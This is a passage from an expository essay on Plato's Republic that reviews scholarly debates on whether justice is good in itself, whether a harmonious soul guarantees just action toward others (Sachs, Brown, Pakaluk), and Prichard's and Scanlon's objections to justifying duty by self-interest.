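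Fossati thinks that scholars have neglected the rewards in Book 10. Socrates classed justice from the start among goods worth having both for themselves and for their consequences, and he never explicitly promised to discuss only one of the two. Fossati also argues that Socrates ranks the rewards after death above everything else, including the good that justice does by itself. This second claim is doubtful. At 614a Socrates says that "these" are nothing compared with what comes after death, but he has just mentioned prizes from gods and men, which come on top of the goods that justice itself provided, so "these" may mean only the prizes. Even if Fossati is right, justice could still be worth having for its own sake. A violinist who values her salary more than her love of playing doesn't necessarily play only for the money.

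### Exercise and other hard cases

Any interpretation should also fit Glaucon's own examples. He thinks people want health and sight both for themselves and for their results, but want medical treatment, exercise and practising medicine only for their results. The table shows how well four accounts of "because of itself" fit these examples and Socrates' treatment of justice.

| | No effects count (Mabbott, Irwin) | What a thing causes by itself counts (White) | Benefits that set the standard count (Payne) | All effects count unless they need recognition (Anderson) |
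|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Health** | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| **Sight** | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits, with odd results |
| **Practising medicine** | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| **Medical treatment** | Fits | Probably fits | Doubtful | Strained |
| **Exercise** | Fits | Probably fits | Doubtful | Strained |
| **Justice in Books 2–9** | Strained | Doubtful | Probably fits | Fits |

Health fits Anderson's account with little trouble, since a healthy person feels well and moves easily, and can also earn a living. Sight is slightly harder. People value their eyes for keeping them from falling into holes, but this benefit doesn't depend on anyone else's recognition, so Anderson can't count it among the things that arise from sight. Those would have to be things like the wages of a ship's lookout.

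Practising medicine benefits both patient and doctor, but in Book 1 Socrates had already separated the health a doctor produces from the fee he earns (346a–e). The patient gets the health, and the doctor gets paid only if somebody recognizes that he has done the work.

Exercise is the hard case for the view that only effects that need recognition count as "things that arise". A woman who runs alone in the hills every morning gets fitter even if nobody ever finds out. On this view, her fitness isn't one of the things that arise, so exercise ought to be good because of itself, but Glaucon says it isn't.

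Anderson accepts the consequence and argues that Glaucon was thinking of prizes when he gave physical training as an example. The word "athletics" comes from *athlon*, the Greek word for a prize, and a speaker in Plato's *Statesman* says that groups train under experts out of love of victory. Socrates does say in Book 3 of the *Republic* that physical training is really for the sake of the soul (410b–412a), but Glaucon is unlikely to have had such a philosophical theory in mind. Anderson makes a similar argument about medical treatment. In the *Iliad*, the wounded warrior Glaucus prays to be healed so that he can return to battle and defend his honour, and Socrates describes workmen who want a quick cure because they have to return to their jobs (406d–e).

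These examples show that some Greeks trained for prizes and took medicine in order to earn wages, but not that these were the usual reasons. A person with a toothache generally just wants it to stop. Anderson concedes that, on his view, Glaucon is inconsistent, because he values health for itself but medical treatment for something other than health. Anderson suggests that Plato made Glaucon inconsistent deliberately, to hint at his limitations. This is possible, but one could defend almost any interpretation of a dialogue by attributing whatever doesn't fit to the speaker's limitations.

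Anderson also argues from grammar. Glaucon says that most people put justice in the burdensome kind, "which" people should practise for wages and a good reputation (358a). The Greek word for "which" is neuter, so it refers to the whole kind and not to justice, which is a feminine noun in Greek. One widely used English translation gets this wrong. If Anderson is right, Glaucon is saying that *all* burdensome goods are worth having only for wages and a good reputation. The grammatical point seems sound, but Glaucon is talking about justice here and may be describing the kind by the feature that matters for justice. A few lines earlier, he says that people want burdensome goods for their wages "and the other things" that arise from them (357d), which most naturally includes fitness. Anderson suggests that "them" could refer to the wages instead, but admits that the sentence structure favours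 the usual translation.

Anderson raises a different objection to Payne's test, that it seems to make exercise and medical treatment good in the same way as justice. Good exercise is exercise that makes people fit, and good treatment is treatment that cures them, so fitness and health are criterial benefits. Payne could answer that justice, unlike exercise, also has a benefit that consists in the activity itself. But then it is mainly this benefit that distinguishes the two kinds of goods, and the appeal to standards adds little.

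White's test works better for exercise than for justice. Exercise makes people fit only if they also eat and rest. But the pleasures of understanding also need favourable circumstances, since a man on the rack can't study. If the test excludes everything that needs help, it excludes some of the pleasures that Socrates relies on in Book 9.

Another test is whether a benefit can outlast the thing that produced it. A runner stays fit for a while after she stops running, and a patient stays cured after the treatment is over. If a pill could make them fit or healthy, they could skip the effort and lose nothing they cared about. Sight is different, because nobody goes on seeing after losing it. The order in a just soul, and the enjoyment that belongs to that order, also seem to end when justice does. A reputation for justice can outlast justice or exist without it, as Glaucon's successful unjust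 man shows. The test classifies all five of Glaucon's examples correctly, and justice as well. But Plato never states it, and it is hard to apply to treatments that have to continue, such as a diabetic's daily insulin.

Glaucon may also not be offering a theory about effects. *Plato on Goods, from Socrates to Glaucon and back* argues that he sorts goods by whether people find them desirable. If so, exercise counts as a burden simply because most people dislike it, whatever its effects. This interpretation also explains why Socrates spends so much time on pleasure in Book 9. He has to show Glaucon that justice benefits people, and also that they could come to find it appealing, a requirement philosophers now call the *resonance constraint*.

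No single account fits every good. On justice, Heinaman and Anderson have the stronger argument, because Socrates counts some of its inner effects as part of its worth in itself. Anderson's extension of this view to every other good is much less well supported. Heinaman's narrower conclusion would hold even if Greek athletes cared only about their health.

### Does Plato value justice as an end?

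If Mabbott and Irwin are right, "good because of itself" means much the same as "having final value". On Irwin's version, a person who wants justice as a part of happiness isn't using it to get something else.

If some effects count, the answer is less obvious. On the traditional interpretation, an unjust man who got all the calm and pleasure of a just one from a drug would still lack what makes justice good because of itself. On Anderson's, he would have much of it, though not all, since Anderson counts justice itself as well as its immediate effects on the soul. Plato would probably say that no such drug is possible, because only a soul ruled by reason can have those pleasures. But this would show only that justice is an indispensable means to them.

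Effects help to explain why something is good, but they don't settle how people should value it. On Korsgaard's distinction between ends and the source of their value, a just person might want justice as an end even if it is worth wanting partly because of what it does for the soul. Bernard Williams's essay *Plato's construction of intrinsic goodness*, excerpted in *Good-makers and good-takers*, goes further, proposing that a thing counts as an intrinsic good when people need to treat it as one and can make sense of doing so. His examples were trust and trustworthiness. People need to be able to rely on one another, and they can't rely on someone who keeps his word only when it suits him. Valuing trustworthiness for its own sake is therefore useful, and explaining this doesn't turn trustworthiness into a mere tool. Williams called this "explanation without reduction".

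Something similar could be true of justice in the *Republic*. The benefits to the soul would explain why people need justice, while the just person cares about being just and doesn't calculate the benefits each time. Plato doesn't say this explicitly, but he has Socrates say that anyone who is going to be happy should *love* justice because of itself (358a), which would be odd if justice were only a means to something else.

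Many modern readers have asked whether Plato bases justice on duty or on consequences. Theories of duty explain what is right without deriving it from what is good, while consequentialist theories define the right act as the one that promotes the good. The brothers demand that Socrates praise justice "itself by itself", which suggests a theory of duty, but they also demand that he show how it benefits the just person, which suggests consequentialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls both readings distortions. Socrates is advising someone who wants to be happy, so he isn't saying that people must be just whatever it does to their lives. But a consequentialist would normally say first what happiness is and then show that justice produces it. Socrates never gives a separate account of happiness, and he works out what a happy life is like at the same time as he works out what justice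 is.

In *Just Prospering?*, Anderson (2024) traces the mismatch to modern and Greek writers asking different questions. Modern moral philosophers spend much of their time on what people owe one another in particular situations, and mostly assume that morality sometimes requires sacrifice. Greek writers thought that most people could usually tell what was just, and wanted to know whether being just was good for the just person. The classicist Arthur Adkins wrote in 1960 that the Greeks were too hard-headed to be just unless it visibly benefited them. Anderson thinks this is exaggerated, because many Greeks sincerely hoped that justice would turn out to be worthwhile even when it seemed to be against their interests. But he agrees that proof that justice harmed the just would have been devastating to them.

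The warning about modern labels is fair, but the question about means and ends remains. Suppose a man returns a bag of gold because he wants to be happy. If happiness consists in acting justly, he wants nothing beyond acting justly, and his motive is hard to distinguish from wanting justice as an end. If happiness is instead a state of calm that justice produces, he wants the calm. Socrates' arguments in Book 9 are compatible with both descriptions. The function argument in Book 1 most clearly supports the first, but it is one of his weakest arguments.

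## Whether a person with a harmonious soul acts justly

The harmony Socrates praises in Books 4 and 9 is a condition of a person's soul. But Glaucon and Adeimantus had asked about how people treat one another, and whether someone who steals and kills without getting caught is better off than someone who doesn't. Socrates connects the two subjects only briefly, in Book 4, where Glaucon agrees without argument that a man with a harmonious soul wouldn't keep gold left in his care. If Glaucon is wrong, a person could have the harmony Plato describes and still act unjustly.

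### Grote's complaint

The nineteenth-century English historian George Grote warned in *Plato, and the Other Companions of Sokrates* that this sense of "justice" was "altogether peculiar to Plato". The word usually covers what people owe to others and can be punished for withholding, and the brothers use it this way in their challenge. In his reply, Socrates uses it for a perfectly regulated mind, which must also be wise, brave and moderate. Grote's example is Aristeides, an Athenian statesman famous for his fairness. He is the sort of man the brothers have in mind, but by Plato's finished account he wasn't just, because he was no philosopher and had never studied the Forms.

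Grote also thought that Plato had left other people out of his account of justice. Parents who tell their children to be just so that others will be just to them are describing an exchange, in which each person has both duties and rights. Plato's just man is happy however others treat him, so it no longer matters whether they do their part. Yet Plato founds his own city on exchange, since people come together because none can supply all their own needs (369b–c). When Socrates asks where justice is in this first, simple city, Adeimantus guesses that it lies in people's dealings with one another (372a).

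Another of Grote's arguments is less successful. Adeimantus says that if everyone learned from childhood that injustice is the greatest evil, people would guard against their own wrongdoing and wouldn't have to guard against one another's (367a). Grote answers that every society takes precautions against injustice, so the theory must be false. But societies also take precautions against dangerous drugs, and that doesn't show the drugs are good for people. The precautions show only that many people *think* they gain by injustice, which Plato never denied.

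### Sachs's argument

A century after Grote, the American philosopher David Sachs turned the complaint about the two senses into a precise objection. His article *A Fallacy in Plato's Republic* (1963), which a set of reading notes called *a community of parts* (2023) quotes at length, contrasts a "vulgar" conception of justice with a "Platonic" one. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The brothers ask whether people who refrain from theft, betrayal, adultery and the like are happier than people who do these things and get away with them.
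2. Socrates argues that people with harmonious souls are happier than people without them.
3. This answers the brothers only if harmony and refraining from such acts go together.
4. Plato doesn't show that they go together.
5. So even if Socrates is right about harmony, he hasn't answered the brothers.

Sachs accepted that Plato believes the harmonious man will behave well by ordinary standards, but complained that Plato doesn't prove it. He doubted that anyone could, because intelligence, courage and self-control seem compatible with many crimes. They appear to guarantee at most that a harmonious man wouldn't commit those crimes "in a foolish, unintelligent, cowardly, or uncontrolled way".

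### Which link Plato needs

Harmony and ordinary justice could be linked in two ways. Perhaps everyone with a harmonious soul treats others justly, or everyone who treats others justly has a harmonious soul. Neither claim implies the other. Of the four possible kinds of people, someone with a harmonious soul who treats others unjustly would disprove only the first claim, and someone who treats others justly without a harmonious soul would disprove only the second.

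| | Harmonious soul | Divided soul |
|---|---|---|
| **Treats others justly** | Returns the gold gladly | Returns the gold through gritted teeth |
| **Treats others unjustly** | A contented thief | The tyrannical man |

Sachs thought that Plato had to establish both that anyone with a harmonious soul acts justly and that anyone who acts justly has a harmonious soul. The first claim rules out a thief with a harmonious soul, and the second rules out a person who returns gold reluctantly. Schiller, in *Just Men and Just Acts in Plato's Republic*, explains that without both claims, Plato could not apply what he has shown about harmonious and disharmonious people directly to honest people and thieves.

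The second link, that anyone who acts justly has a harmonious soul, is plainly false, because some people do what is right for the wrong reasons. The money-lover of Book 8, for example, is honest only out of fear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Plato doesn't need this link. He needs the first link, that a person with a harmonious soul acts justly, and the weaker claim that acting justly *tends* to make a soul harmonious, which would give people with divided souls a reason to start acting justly.

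This seems right, but it limits what Plato has shown. A man might return every deposit reluctantly all his life and never become any calmer. Plato has argued that this man would be happier if he had a harmonious soul, but not that he is happier than a thief whose soul is equally divided.

### Whether Plato changed the subject

Some of Sachs's critics deny that Plato's justice and ordinary justice are separate subjects that need linking. Raphael Demos, who replied to Sachs in 1964, pointed out that justice commonly means giving everyone their due, and that a harmonious soul gives each of its parts its due. On this view, Plato keeps the ordinary meaning of "justice" and changes only the picture of the soul, which he treats as a small community.

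But a community can be fair to its own members and ruthless to everyone else. Weiss, in *Socrates and Thrasymachus on Perfect and Imperfect Injustice*, gives the example of the gang of thieves in Book 1, whose fairness to one another only makes them better at wronging outsiders. A person whose soul has cooperating parts might likewise treat other people unjustly. According to *a community of parts*, Demos himself remarked that a living body looks after only its own health, and asked why a man who had put his own life in order should care about order in anyone else's.

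Penner gives a bolder reply in *Platonic Justice and What We Mean by 'Justice'*. He thinks Sachs wrongly assumed that what people mean by a word settles what they are talking about. Early Greeks called epilepsy "the Sacred Disease" because they thought a god or spirit caused the seizures. But parents who sent for help wanted it for whatever was really wrong with their child, so a doctor who told them about a disorder of the brain would not have been changing the subject. Similarly, Thrasymachus wants to talk about whatever justice really is, so if justice is a condition of the soul, he has been talking about that condition all along.

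This is a good answer to the charge that Plato merely plays on two meanings of a word, but Plato still needs to link harmony to just action. The doctor can say that the Sacred Disease is a brain disorder because the disorder explains the seizures. If he pointed to a brain feature equally common in children who had never had a seizure, the parents could reasonably say he had found something else. Similarly, Plato can say that justice is harmony only if harmony explains why just people leave other people's property alone. Penner accepts that Plato needs to give his readers at least an initial case for such a surprising identification.

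Jacqueline Chin, in *Inner Justice, Ordinary Justice and Just Action in the Polis*, argues that the link doesn't matter. She says Glaucon and Adeimantus have no definition of justice, only a mix of intuitions that Book 1 has already called into question, so Socrates has no settled ordinary conception to depart from. She reads the question about the gold as a rough thought experiment about the ideal city's citizens, not as a test of the definition against common opinion. The brothers do lack a definition, but people can recognize clear cases without one, and nobody in the conversation doubts that it was unjust for the man with the ring to murder the king. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a cruder example. If Socrates' account had required people to torture red-headed children for fun, it would not have been an account of what the brothers were asking about.

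### How much Plato can revise

Julia Annas, a scholar of ancient philosophy, takes a middle position. According to Chin, she denies that harmony guarantees ordinary justice and stresses that the laws of Plato's city would have shocked his first readers. But she thinks he uses ordinary precepts as an unspoken check on his theory, because an ethical theory that confirmed hardly any of our moral judgements would have no claim on us. Chin objects that this makes Plato sound like Aristotle, who respected common opinion much more than Plato did.

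Some revisions to the ordinary view of justice are easier to accept than others. Many readers dislike that Plato's rulers tell the citizens useful falsehoods (414b–c), but they can imagine thinking it just in some circumstances, as they can with a doctor who lies to a frightened patient. Socrates had already found an exception to the rule of returning what one owes. So Plato needs harmonious people to act justly in the central cases, but not to keep every ordinary rule. If his theory implied that the murder of the Lydian king was just, he would be recommending what Thrasymachus recommends rather than revising the ordinary view of justice.

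In *Justice and the Supposed Fallacy of Irrelevance in Plato's Republic?* (*Polis*, 2020), Sean Skedzielewski goes further and rejects both links. On his interpretation, Plato uses harmony to explain conventional morality, not to justify every part of it. An act is good or bad because of its effect on the soul, and conventions are people's attempts, with only partial understanding, to say which acts are good and which are bad. His evidence, quoted in *a community of parts*, comes from the passage about the many-headed beast in Book 9, where Socrates suggests that people have long condemned licentiousness because it lets the beast loose, and luxury and softness because they make the spirited part cowardly (589c–590b).

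Skedzielewski is probably right that Plato wants to explain common morality, and he is surely right about the second link. But the examples he quotes are all faults of self-indulgence or temper. People plausibly disapprove of gluttony because of what it does to the glutton, but they disapprove of embezzlement mainly because it harms the victim. Socrates does mention a man who takes gold unjustly (589d–e), but he assumes that taking it enslaves the best part of the man's soul. That assumption is the first link, and without it Plato would have no objection to a thief whose soul came to no harm.

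### Quiet appetites

The most obvious argument that a harmonious person acts justly starts from why people steal. Mostly they want money or the things it buys, and a harmonious person doesn't want these very much. In Book 6 Socrates compares desire to a stream. When it runs strongly towards learning, less is left for other channels, so a true lover of wisdom won't be greedy. And a man who is neither greedy nor cowardly, he says, will hardly turn out to be unjust (485d–486b).

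Gregory Vlastos defended a link of roughly this strength. According to Chin, he distinguished people who are honest only to get what they want from people who respect virtue and have a firm disposition to act justly. He thought harmony ensured the second sort of honesty but had nothing to do with the first.

Plato's comparison of desire to a stream explains why a harmonious man isn't an ordinary thief. It also rules out one kind of calm, disciplined criminal. In Chin's example, a man returns a deposit of gold today so that someone will trust him with a larger one tomorrow. He is perfectly steady, but he lacks harmony in Plato's sense because his reason serves his appetite.

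Pakaluk (2005) gives a harder case in *Minding the Gap*. A philosopher works in an office from nine to five so that he can study in the evenings. He discovers that he could transfer a million dollars to his own account by entering a simple code in a ledger, and he knows that nobody would ever find out. The money would otherwise go to the company's dissolute chief executive as a bonus. The philosopher would use it to fund a lifetime of quiet and rather austere study. Pakaluk finds it implausible that taking the money would require any disharmony in the philosopher's soul.

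Weak appetites wouldn't stop the philosopher from stealing, because his motive isn't greed. He wants the money so that he can study, which is what a harmonious soul loves most. Just acts are supposed to preserve harmony, but thirty years of uninterrupted study might preserve it better than thirty years in an office. Socrates could reply that a philosopher whose reason is really wise will see that theft is bad for him, but this assumes what the argument was meant to show.

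### Raised to be honest

Eric Brown, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the *Republic*, thinks the account of children's education in Books 2 and 3 supplies the missing link between harmony and just action. Rachel Singpurwalla has also looked for it there. Well-brought-up children learn to love what is fine and hate what is shameful before they are old enough to understand why (401e–402a), and Socrates expects these attitudes to last. Brown suggests that Socrates may be assuming that nobody becomes harmonious without a good upbringing, and that anyone brought up well will do what is right. That would explain why Socrates spends so little time on the question about the gold.

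In the discussion under Pakaluk's article, Brown says that the idea of taking the million dollars wouldn't occur to the philosopher in the office. On this account, the philosopher would leave the money alone without weighing it against his principles.

Pakaluk objects that "a good upbringing" begs the question. Thrasymachus could design an upbringing that taught children to be calm, brave and self-controlled, and also to take whatever they safely could. Spartan upbringing was a little like this. According to the Greek writer Xenophon, the Spartans made boys steal food and whipped the ones who got caught, to teach them to steal better. The boys seem to have learned discipline and theft together, but their elders approved of the stealing, so it may not have made them any less loyal to Sparta.

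Brown answers that the link between a harmonious soul and just action is broadly empirical and depends on human nature. It may be a fact that nobody can have a harmonious soul without a deep commitment against stealing and the like, just as nobody can stay healthy without certain vitamins. Being able to imagine a harmonious thief does not show that one could exist, since we can also imagine a man who lives on gravel. Brown admits that this claim is bold and that only a complete science of human nature could establish it. He also sometimes doubts that Plato held it, because Plato is so nervous about letting even the best-educated guardians touch money.

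Brown is right that an imaginary thief can't refute a claim about what human beings are actually like. But in that case, as Pakaluk says, Brown has filled a gap in Plato's reasoning with a premise that Plato hasn't supported. Even if everyone who goes through Plato's schools turns out both harmonious and honest, this might be because the schools teach the two separately, rather than because harmony requires honesty. A school that taught every pupil to swim and to read Latin would produce a perfect correlation between the two skills, though neither depends on the other. If harmony and honesty were independent in the same way, the benefits of harmony would give nobody a reason to be honest.

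### Hume's sensible knave

Hume's sensible knave, who appears near the end of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), is more modest than Thrasymachus's tyrant and more sociable than the man with the ring. He accepts honesty as a general rule, keeps his promises, pays his debts, and values the trust that makes business and friendship possible. But he occasionally sees a chance to make a good deal of money by a fraud that nobody will detect and that will not noticeably harm society, and he thinks it wisest to take it.

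Hume admits that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, it will be hard to find one that convinces him. An honest man's heart rebels against the idea, and if the knave's doesn't, he has lost an important motive to be virtuous. Hume nevertheless gives two reasons for not envying him. First, people who intend to cheat only in moderation tend to meet a temptation they can't resist, and so ruin their reputations. Second, even a knave who is never caught gives up peace of mind, the consciousness of his own integrity and the satisfaction of looking back on his conduct. He exchanges these for "worthless toys and gewgaws", when the best pleasures, such as conversation, study and the beauty of nature, cost very little.

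The first reason is a fair warning, but only to knaves with poor self-control. The second explains very well why an honest person should be glad to be honest, but it has less force against the knave, since someone who doesn't care about integrity won't miss the consciousness of having it. Hume seems to know this, and doesn't claim to have proved that every knave is worse off.

Plato claims that a person with a harmonious soul acts justly, so he has to show more than Hume does. He must say that the knave's soul is disordered even though the knave has friends and moderate desires and sleeps well. Brown suggests that a soul might fall short of full harmony without the person ever noticing a disturbance. But Socrates had recommended harmony by pointing to the tyrant's fear, regret and frustration. If disharmony can be painless, he can't use those symptoms to show that the knave's soul is disordered,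 and it is less clear why the knave should mind if it is.

### Honest people in turmoil

The opposite case is a woman who drinks too much, despises herself for it, and is torn every evening between wanting to drink and knowing she shouldn't. She is also scrupulously fair. She pays her employees before herself, admits mistakes nobody would have traced to her, and has never betrayed a confidence. By Plato's definition she isn't just, because her appetite doesn't accept the rule of reason.

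The case counts against the claim that harmony is what justice *is*, but not against the first link, which concerns only people who are harmonious. Most people would readily call her just and say that her problem is a lack of self-control. Unlike the money-lover who is honest out of fear, she does the right thing because she thinks it right.

Plato can soften the verdict by saying that justice comes in degrees, and that people who fall short of the ideal can still approximate it (472c–d). But on this view she becomes more just as she drinks less, even if she treats everyone exactly as she did before. It would be more natural to say that she becomes more moderate.

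### Helping as well as not harming

The cases so far have mostly been about refraining from wrong, but justice in the *Republic* also includes positive duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Socrates never rejects the suggestion in Book 1 that justice involves helping friends, that he counts neglect of parents and of the gods as unjust (443a), and that he treats doing one's own job for the city as the image of justice (443c). On its reading, Socrates gestures briefly, in the lines about the gold, towards showing that harmonious people refrain from wrong, but does nothing to show that they fulfil their positive duties.

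Refraining from injustice and doing what justice requires need different explanations. A man with quiet appetites has no motive to pick somebody's pocket. But if he finds a wallet in the street, his quiet appetites also give him no motive to spend the afternoon looking for its owner. Pakaluk describes a similar case, in which a customer pays more than the agreed price. The seller might do nothing about it even without any inner disturbance.

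In *The Parts and Whole of Plato's Republic*, Ford and Laurence offer one way to explain positive duties. On their reading, Socrates compares the soul with the city because he thinks a person is by nature *part* of a city, as a hand is part of a body, and not merely because the two are alike. Explaining what makes a person healthy therefore requires explaining what that person does for the city. Glaucon and Thrasymachus think of social life as a contest, like checkers, in which one player's success is the other's failure. Socrates thinks of it as more like felling a tree with a two-man saw, where if one partner tires, the other pulls harder because they succeed or fail together.

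This fits the ideal city well and makes sense of Plato's frequent comparisons between cities and bodies. It applies much less well to Glaucon's just man, whose city tortures and crucifies him. It also assumes that cities are natural wholes, which is roughly what someone who thinks of justice as a truce would deny. Even sawyers who work together have to divide the money afterward, so their interests can still conflict.

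A second explanation appeals to knowledge. Socrates says that a philosopher who spends his time with the Forms will try to imitate their order (500b–d). Several scholars, including Terence Irwin and Richard Kraut, take this to mean that he will also want to create order in other people's lives. Demos had similarly suggested that to love justice is to want to see it in human beings generally, not only in oneself. If so, knowing the good would move philosophers to help others. But a person can love order without wanting to spread it, just as many people who love music are content to listen. The explanation also leaves everyone else's positive duties unexplained, because only philosophers would have this knowledge. Plato's own description of philosophers who have to choose between contemplating the Forms and helping their fellow citizens provides a test of this idea.

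### Back into the cave

In Book 7 Socrates compares most people to prisoners in a cave who take shadows on the wall for reality. A philosopher has climbed out into the sunlight, but in the ideal city philosophers may not stay there. After their higher studies they must go back down and spend fifteen years in practical offices. From the age of fifty they take turns at ruling and spend the rest of their time on philosophy (539e–540b). Glaucon protests that this wrongs them by making them live a worse life when they could live a better one (519d).

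Socrates doesn't deny that they would rather study. In fact he says that a city is best governed when its rulers are the people least eager to rule (520d). But three of his claims now seem to conflict:

1. It is just for the philosophers to rule, and unjust for them to refuse.
2. People are always happier being just than unjust.
3. These philosophers would be happier if they went on studying.

M. B. Foster argued in the 1930s that Plato always defends justice by its effect on happiness. In an extract in *a community of parts*, he concedes to his opponent Mabbott that this passage is an exception, and says that it is inconsistent with the rest of the *Republic*'s moral philosophy. Other scholars have tried to remove the inconsistency.

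One proposal is that ruling is in the philosophers' interest after all, because the penalty for refusing is to be ruled by someone worse (347c). This gives a city's only philosopher a good reason to rule, but if there are thirty, any one of them could refuse and leave the work to the other twenty-nine.

Kraut and Irwin would say that philosophers want to rule because they want to put the city in order. This would refute the third claim, but it is hard to reconcile with the text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts eight places where Socrates says that the philosophers will have to be *compelled* to rule or do their part. It proposes instead that a law compels them, and that their justice moves them to obey it. A philosopher who refused would then have to live as a lawbreaker, against commitments she has had since childhood. The happy life of study that Glaucon has in mind would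 not be open to her, because she could have it only by becoming unjust. This is probably the best defence of Plato's consistency, but it relies on the bridge through education, because it assumes that she couldn't break the law and remain in harmony with herself.

Roslyn Weiss draws a more radical conclusion in *Appreciating Republic 1*. She thinks something must be wrong with rulers who find ruling distasteful, because good rulers care about the people in their charge. She reads Book 1 as a warning not to accept the later books at face value, and she finds in it the true account of justice, which concerns how one treats others, not how the parts of one's soul are arranged. It is hard to believe that Plato developed a theory over so many pages so that readers would reject it. But her description of a good ruler is surely right, and harmony alone doesn't seem to produce such a ruler.

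Socrates tells the philosophers in the ideal city that they should rule because they owe the city for their education, and he doesn't appeal to harmony (520a–c). He says that philosophers in other cities grow up by themselves and owe nobody for it, so they may fairly stay out of politics. He is confident that those in the ideal city will agree to rule, since he is making a just demand of just people (520e). His argument is a good one, but it relies on reciprocity, the part of ordinary justice that Grote accused Plato of leaving out.

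## Whether harmony is the right kind of reason to be just

When Socrates asks the philosophers of the ideal city to go back into the cave and govern, he argues that they owe the city for their education, not that governing will keep their souls in order. The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard (1871–1947) would probably have approved of this argument, but he objected to the main argument of the *Republic*. He thought a debt can oblige a person to act, but the prospect of being better off can't. If he was right, Plato would have given the wrong reason to be just even if he had proved that harmonious people always act justly and are always happier.

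### Wanting to be just and being obliged to be

Prichard made the objection in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912). He describes a person who takes her duties for granted until she finds them irksome, notices how much she gives up for them, and wonders whether she would be justified in simply having a good time. Like Glaucon, she still feels that she ought to do her duty, so she asks for a proof. Prichard thought that moral philosophers had mostly been trying to supply this proof and that nobody could.

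Some philosophers say that a person should do her duty because it will make her happy. Prichard thought this was a mistake, and he took Plato as the most significant example because Plato is the philosopher we are least willing to accuse of it. He drew his evidence from Plato's vocabulary. Thrasymachus calls justice "another's good", so to refute him Socrates has to show that it is one's own good. Prichard added that a Greek verb meaning "to be profitable" is the key to both the problem and Plato's solution.

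Suppose the woman asks why she should keep a promise that will cost her money. We might convince her that people who keep their promises prosper, just as we might persuade her to take an unpleasant medicine by convincing her it will cure her. Or we might convince her that she would enjoy keeping it, as people enjoy playing golf. Prichard said that an answer like this, even if it succeeds, "only makes us want to keep" our engagements and doesn't convince us that we ought to. He thought Kant was making the same point in distinguishing hypothetical imperatives, which tell people how to get what they want, from categorical ones, which apply whatever they want.

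Other philosophers answer that just acts are good in themselves. A follower of Plato might say that returning a deposit is good because it expresses a good soul. Prichard replied that when we call an act good in itself, we are thinking of its motive. If the motive is a sense of duty, we must already believe that the act is a duty, so its goodness can't be our reason for believing that. If the motive is affection or gratitude, the act may be admirable, but its goodness doesn't create an obligation, since nobody can have a duty to act from a particular feeling.

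Prichard himself thought that people recognize obligations directly. Once a man notices that someone has done him a service and that he could now repay it, he sees that he ought to, just as he sees that a three-sided figure must have three angles. Reasoning can help him notice the relevant facts. For example, he may not realize that telling a certain story would be wrong until he works out that it would hurt someone in the audience. But if he begins to doubt that people should repay their debts, he can resolve the doubt only by putting himself in a debtor's position or imagining it vividly.

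Prichard returned to Plato in "Duty and Interest", his inaugural lecture as a professor at Oxford in 1928. Its main argument, as Hurka (2010) explains in *Underivative Duty*, is that if a duty has force only because it benefits the person who does it, then her real duty is to benefit herself, and keeping promises is just one way of doing so. A philosopher who defends promise-keeping this way has replaced it with a different duty. Prichard thought Plato argued as he did because Plato took "desire for some good to oneself" to be the only motive of deliberate action (quoted in Lesley Brown, 2012, *Glaucon's Challenge, Rational Egoism and Ordinary Morality*).

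Hurka calls this interpretation of Plato uncharitable, and it fits the text badly. In Book 4 Socrates insists that thirst is a desire for drink, not for *good* drink, so he doesn't think every desire aims at the person's own good. Prichard could reply that he was talking only about deliberate action, but philosophers who agree to govern because the demand is just seem to act deliberately too. Hurka still thinks Prichard's criticism holds despite his misreadings, because one can restate it without any claim about what motivates people.

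### Whether Glaucon's question is a mistake

Copp (2010), in *The Wrong Answer to an Improper Question?*, argues that Prichard treated two questions as one. In his example, a bus passenger notices that an old man's wallet is about to slip out of his pocket. She might ask whether morality really forbids her to take it, or she might be sure that it does and ask why that should matter to her. Prichard's claim that obligations are self-evident is relevant only to the first question. Copp adds that even a self-evident truth may have a proof, although nobody needs the proof to know it.

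Glaucon is asking Aurelia's second question. He accepts that the man with the ring acted unjustly in killing the king, but wants to know why anyone who could get away with such an act should care that it is unjust.

Prichard would have denied that there is a separate question here. According to Hurka, he believed that "ought" has only one genuine sense, the moral one, so "Why ought I to do what I morally ought to do?" has no answer except "Because you ought to". But Hurka concedes that this settles very little. Someone like Thrasymachus could agree that "ought" has only a moral sense and still say that people ought only to satisfy their own desires.

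Hurka's better reply is to compare how sure we are of each view. Suppose a man wants above all to be rich, and his most effective plan is to kill his cousin and inherit her money. If people ought to do whatever satisfies their desires, he ought to kill her. Most of us are much more certain that he ought not to than we are of any theory about desires. Hurka compares this with Moore's answer to philosophers who doubted that the external world exists. Moore said he had better reason to believe in ordinary objects than in their theories.

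This is a good answer to Thrasymachus, and it suggests that nobody has to wait for Plato's proof before acting justly. It is less helpful to Glaucon, who already thinks justice is worthwhile and wants to understand why. Socrates might tell him that justice is worth choosing because it benefits the just person. Prichard's lasting objection is that even if justice always does so, the benefit may not be what makes it worth choosing.

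### Scanlon's dilemma

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed this objection in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He asked how the fact that an act is wrong gives people a reason not to do it, and called the difficulty of answering "Prichard's dilemma". Rieder (2015), in *How to Solve Prichard's Dilemma*, sets it out in detail, and one can put it as an argument:

1. Any explanation of why people have reason to be moral appeals either to a moral consideration or to a non-moral one.
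2. An explanation that appeals to a moral consideration is trivial, because it takes for granted that morality gives people reasons.
3. An explanation that appeals to a non-moral consideration is irrelevant to morality, because it offers people an outside incentive.
4. A satisfactory explanation is neither trivial nor irrelevant.
5. So no explanation of why people have reason to be moral is satisfactory.

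Suppose someone asks why she should give money to famine relief. "Because it's your duty" is trivial if she wants to know why duties matter. "Because you'll feel good afterwards" gives her new information, but it seems the wrong reason for feeding starving people. Scanlon thought he could avoid both problems by finding a moral consideration that still explains something.

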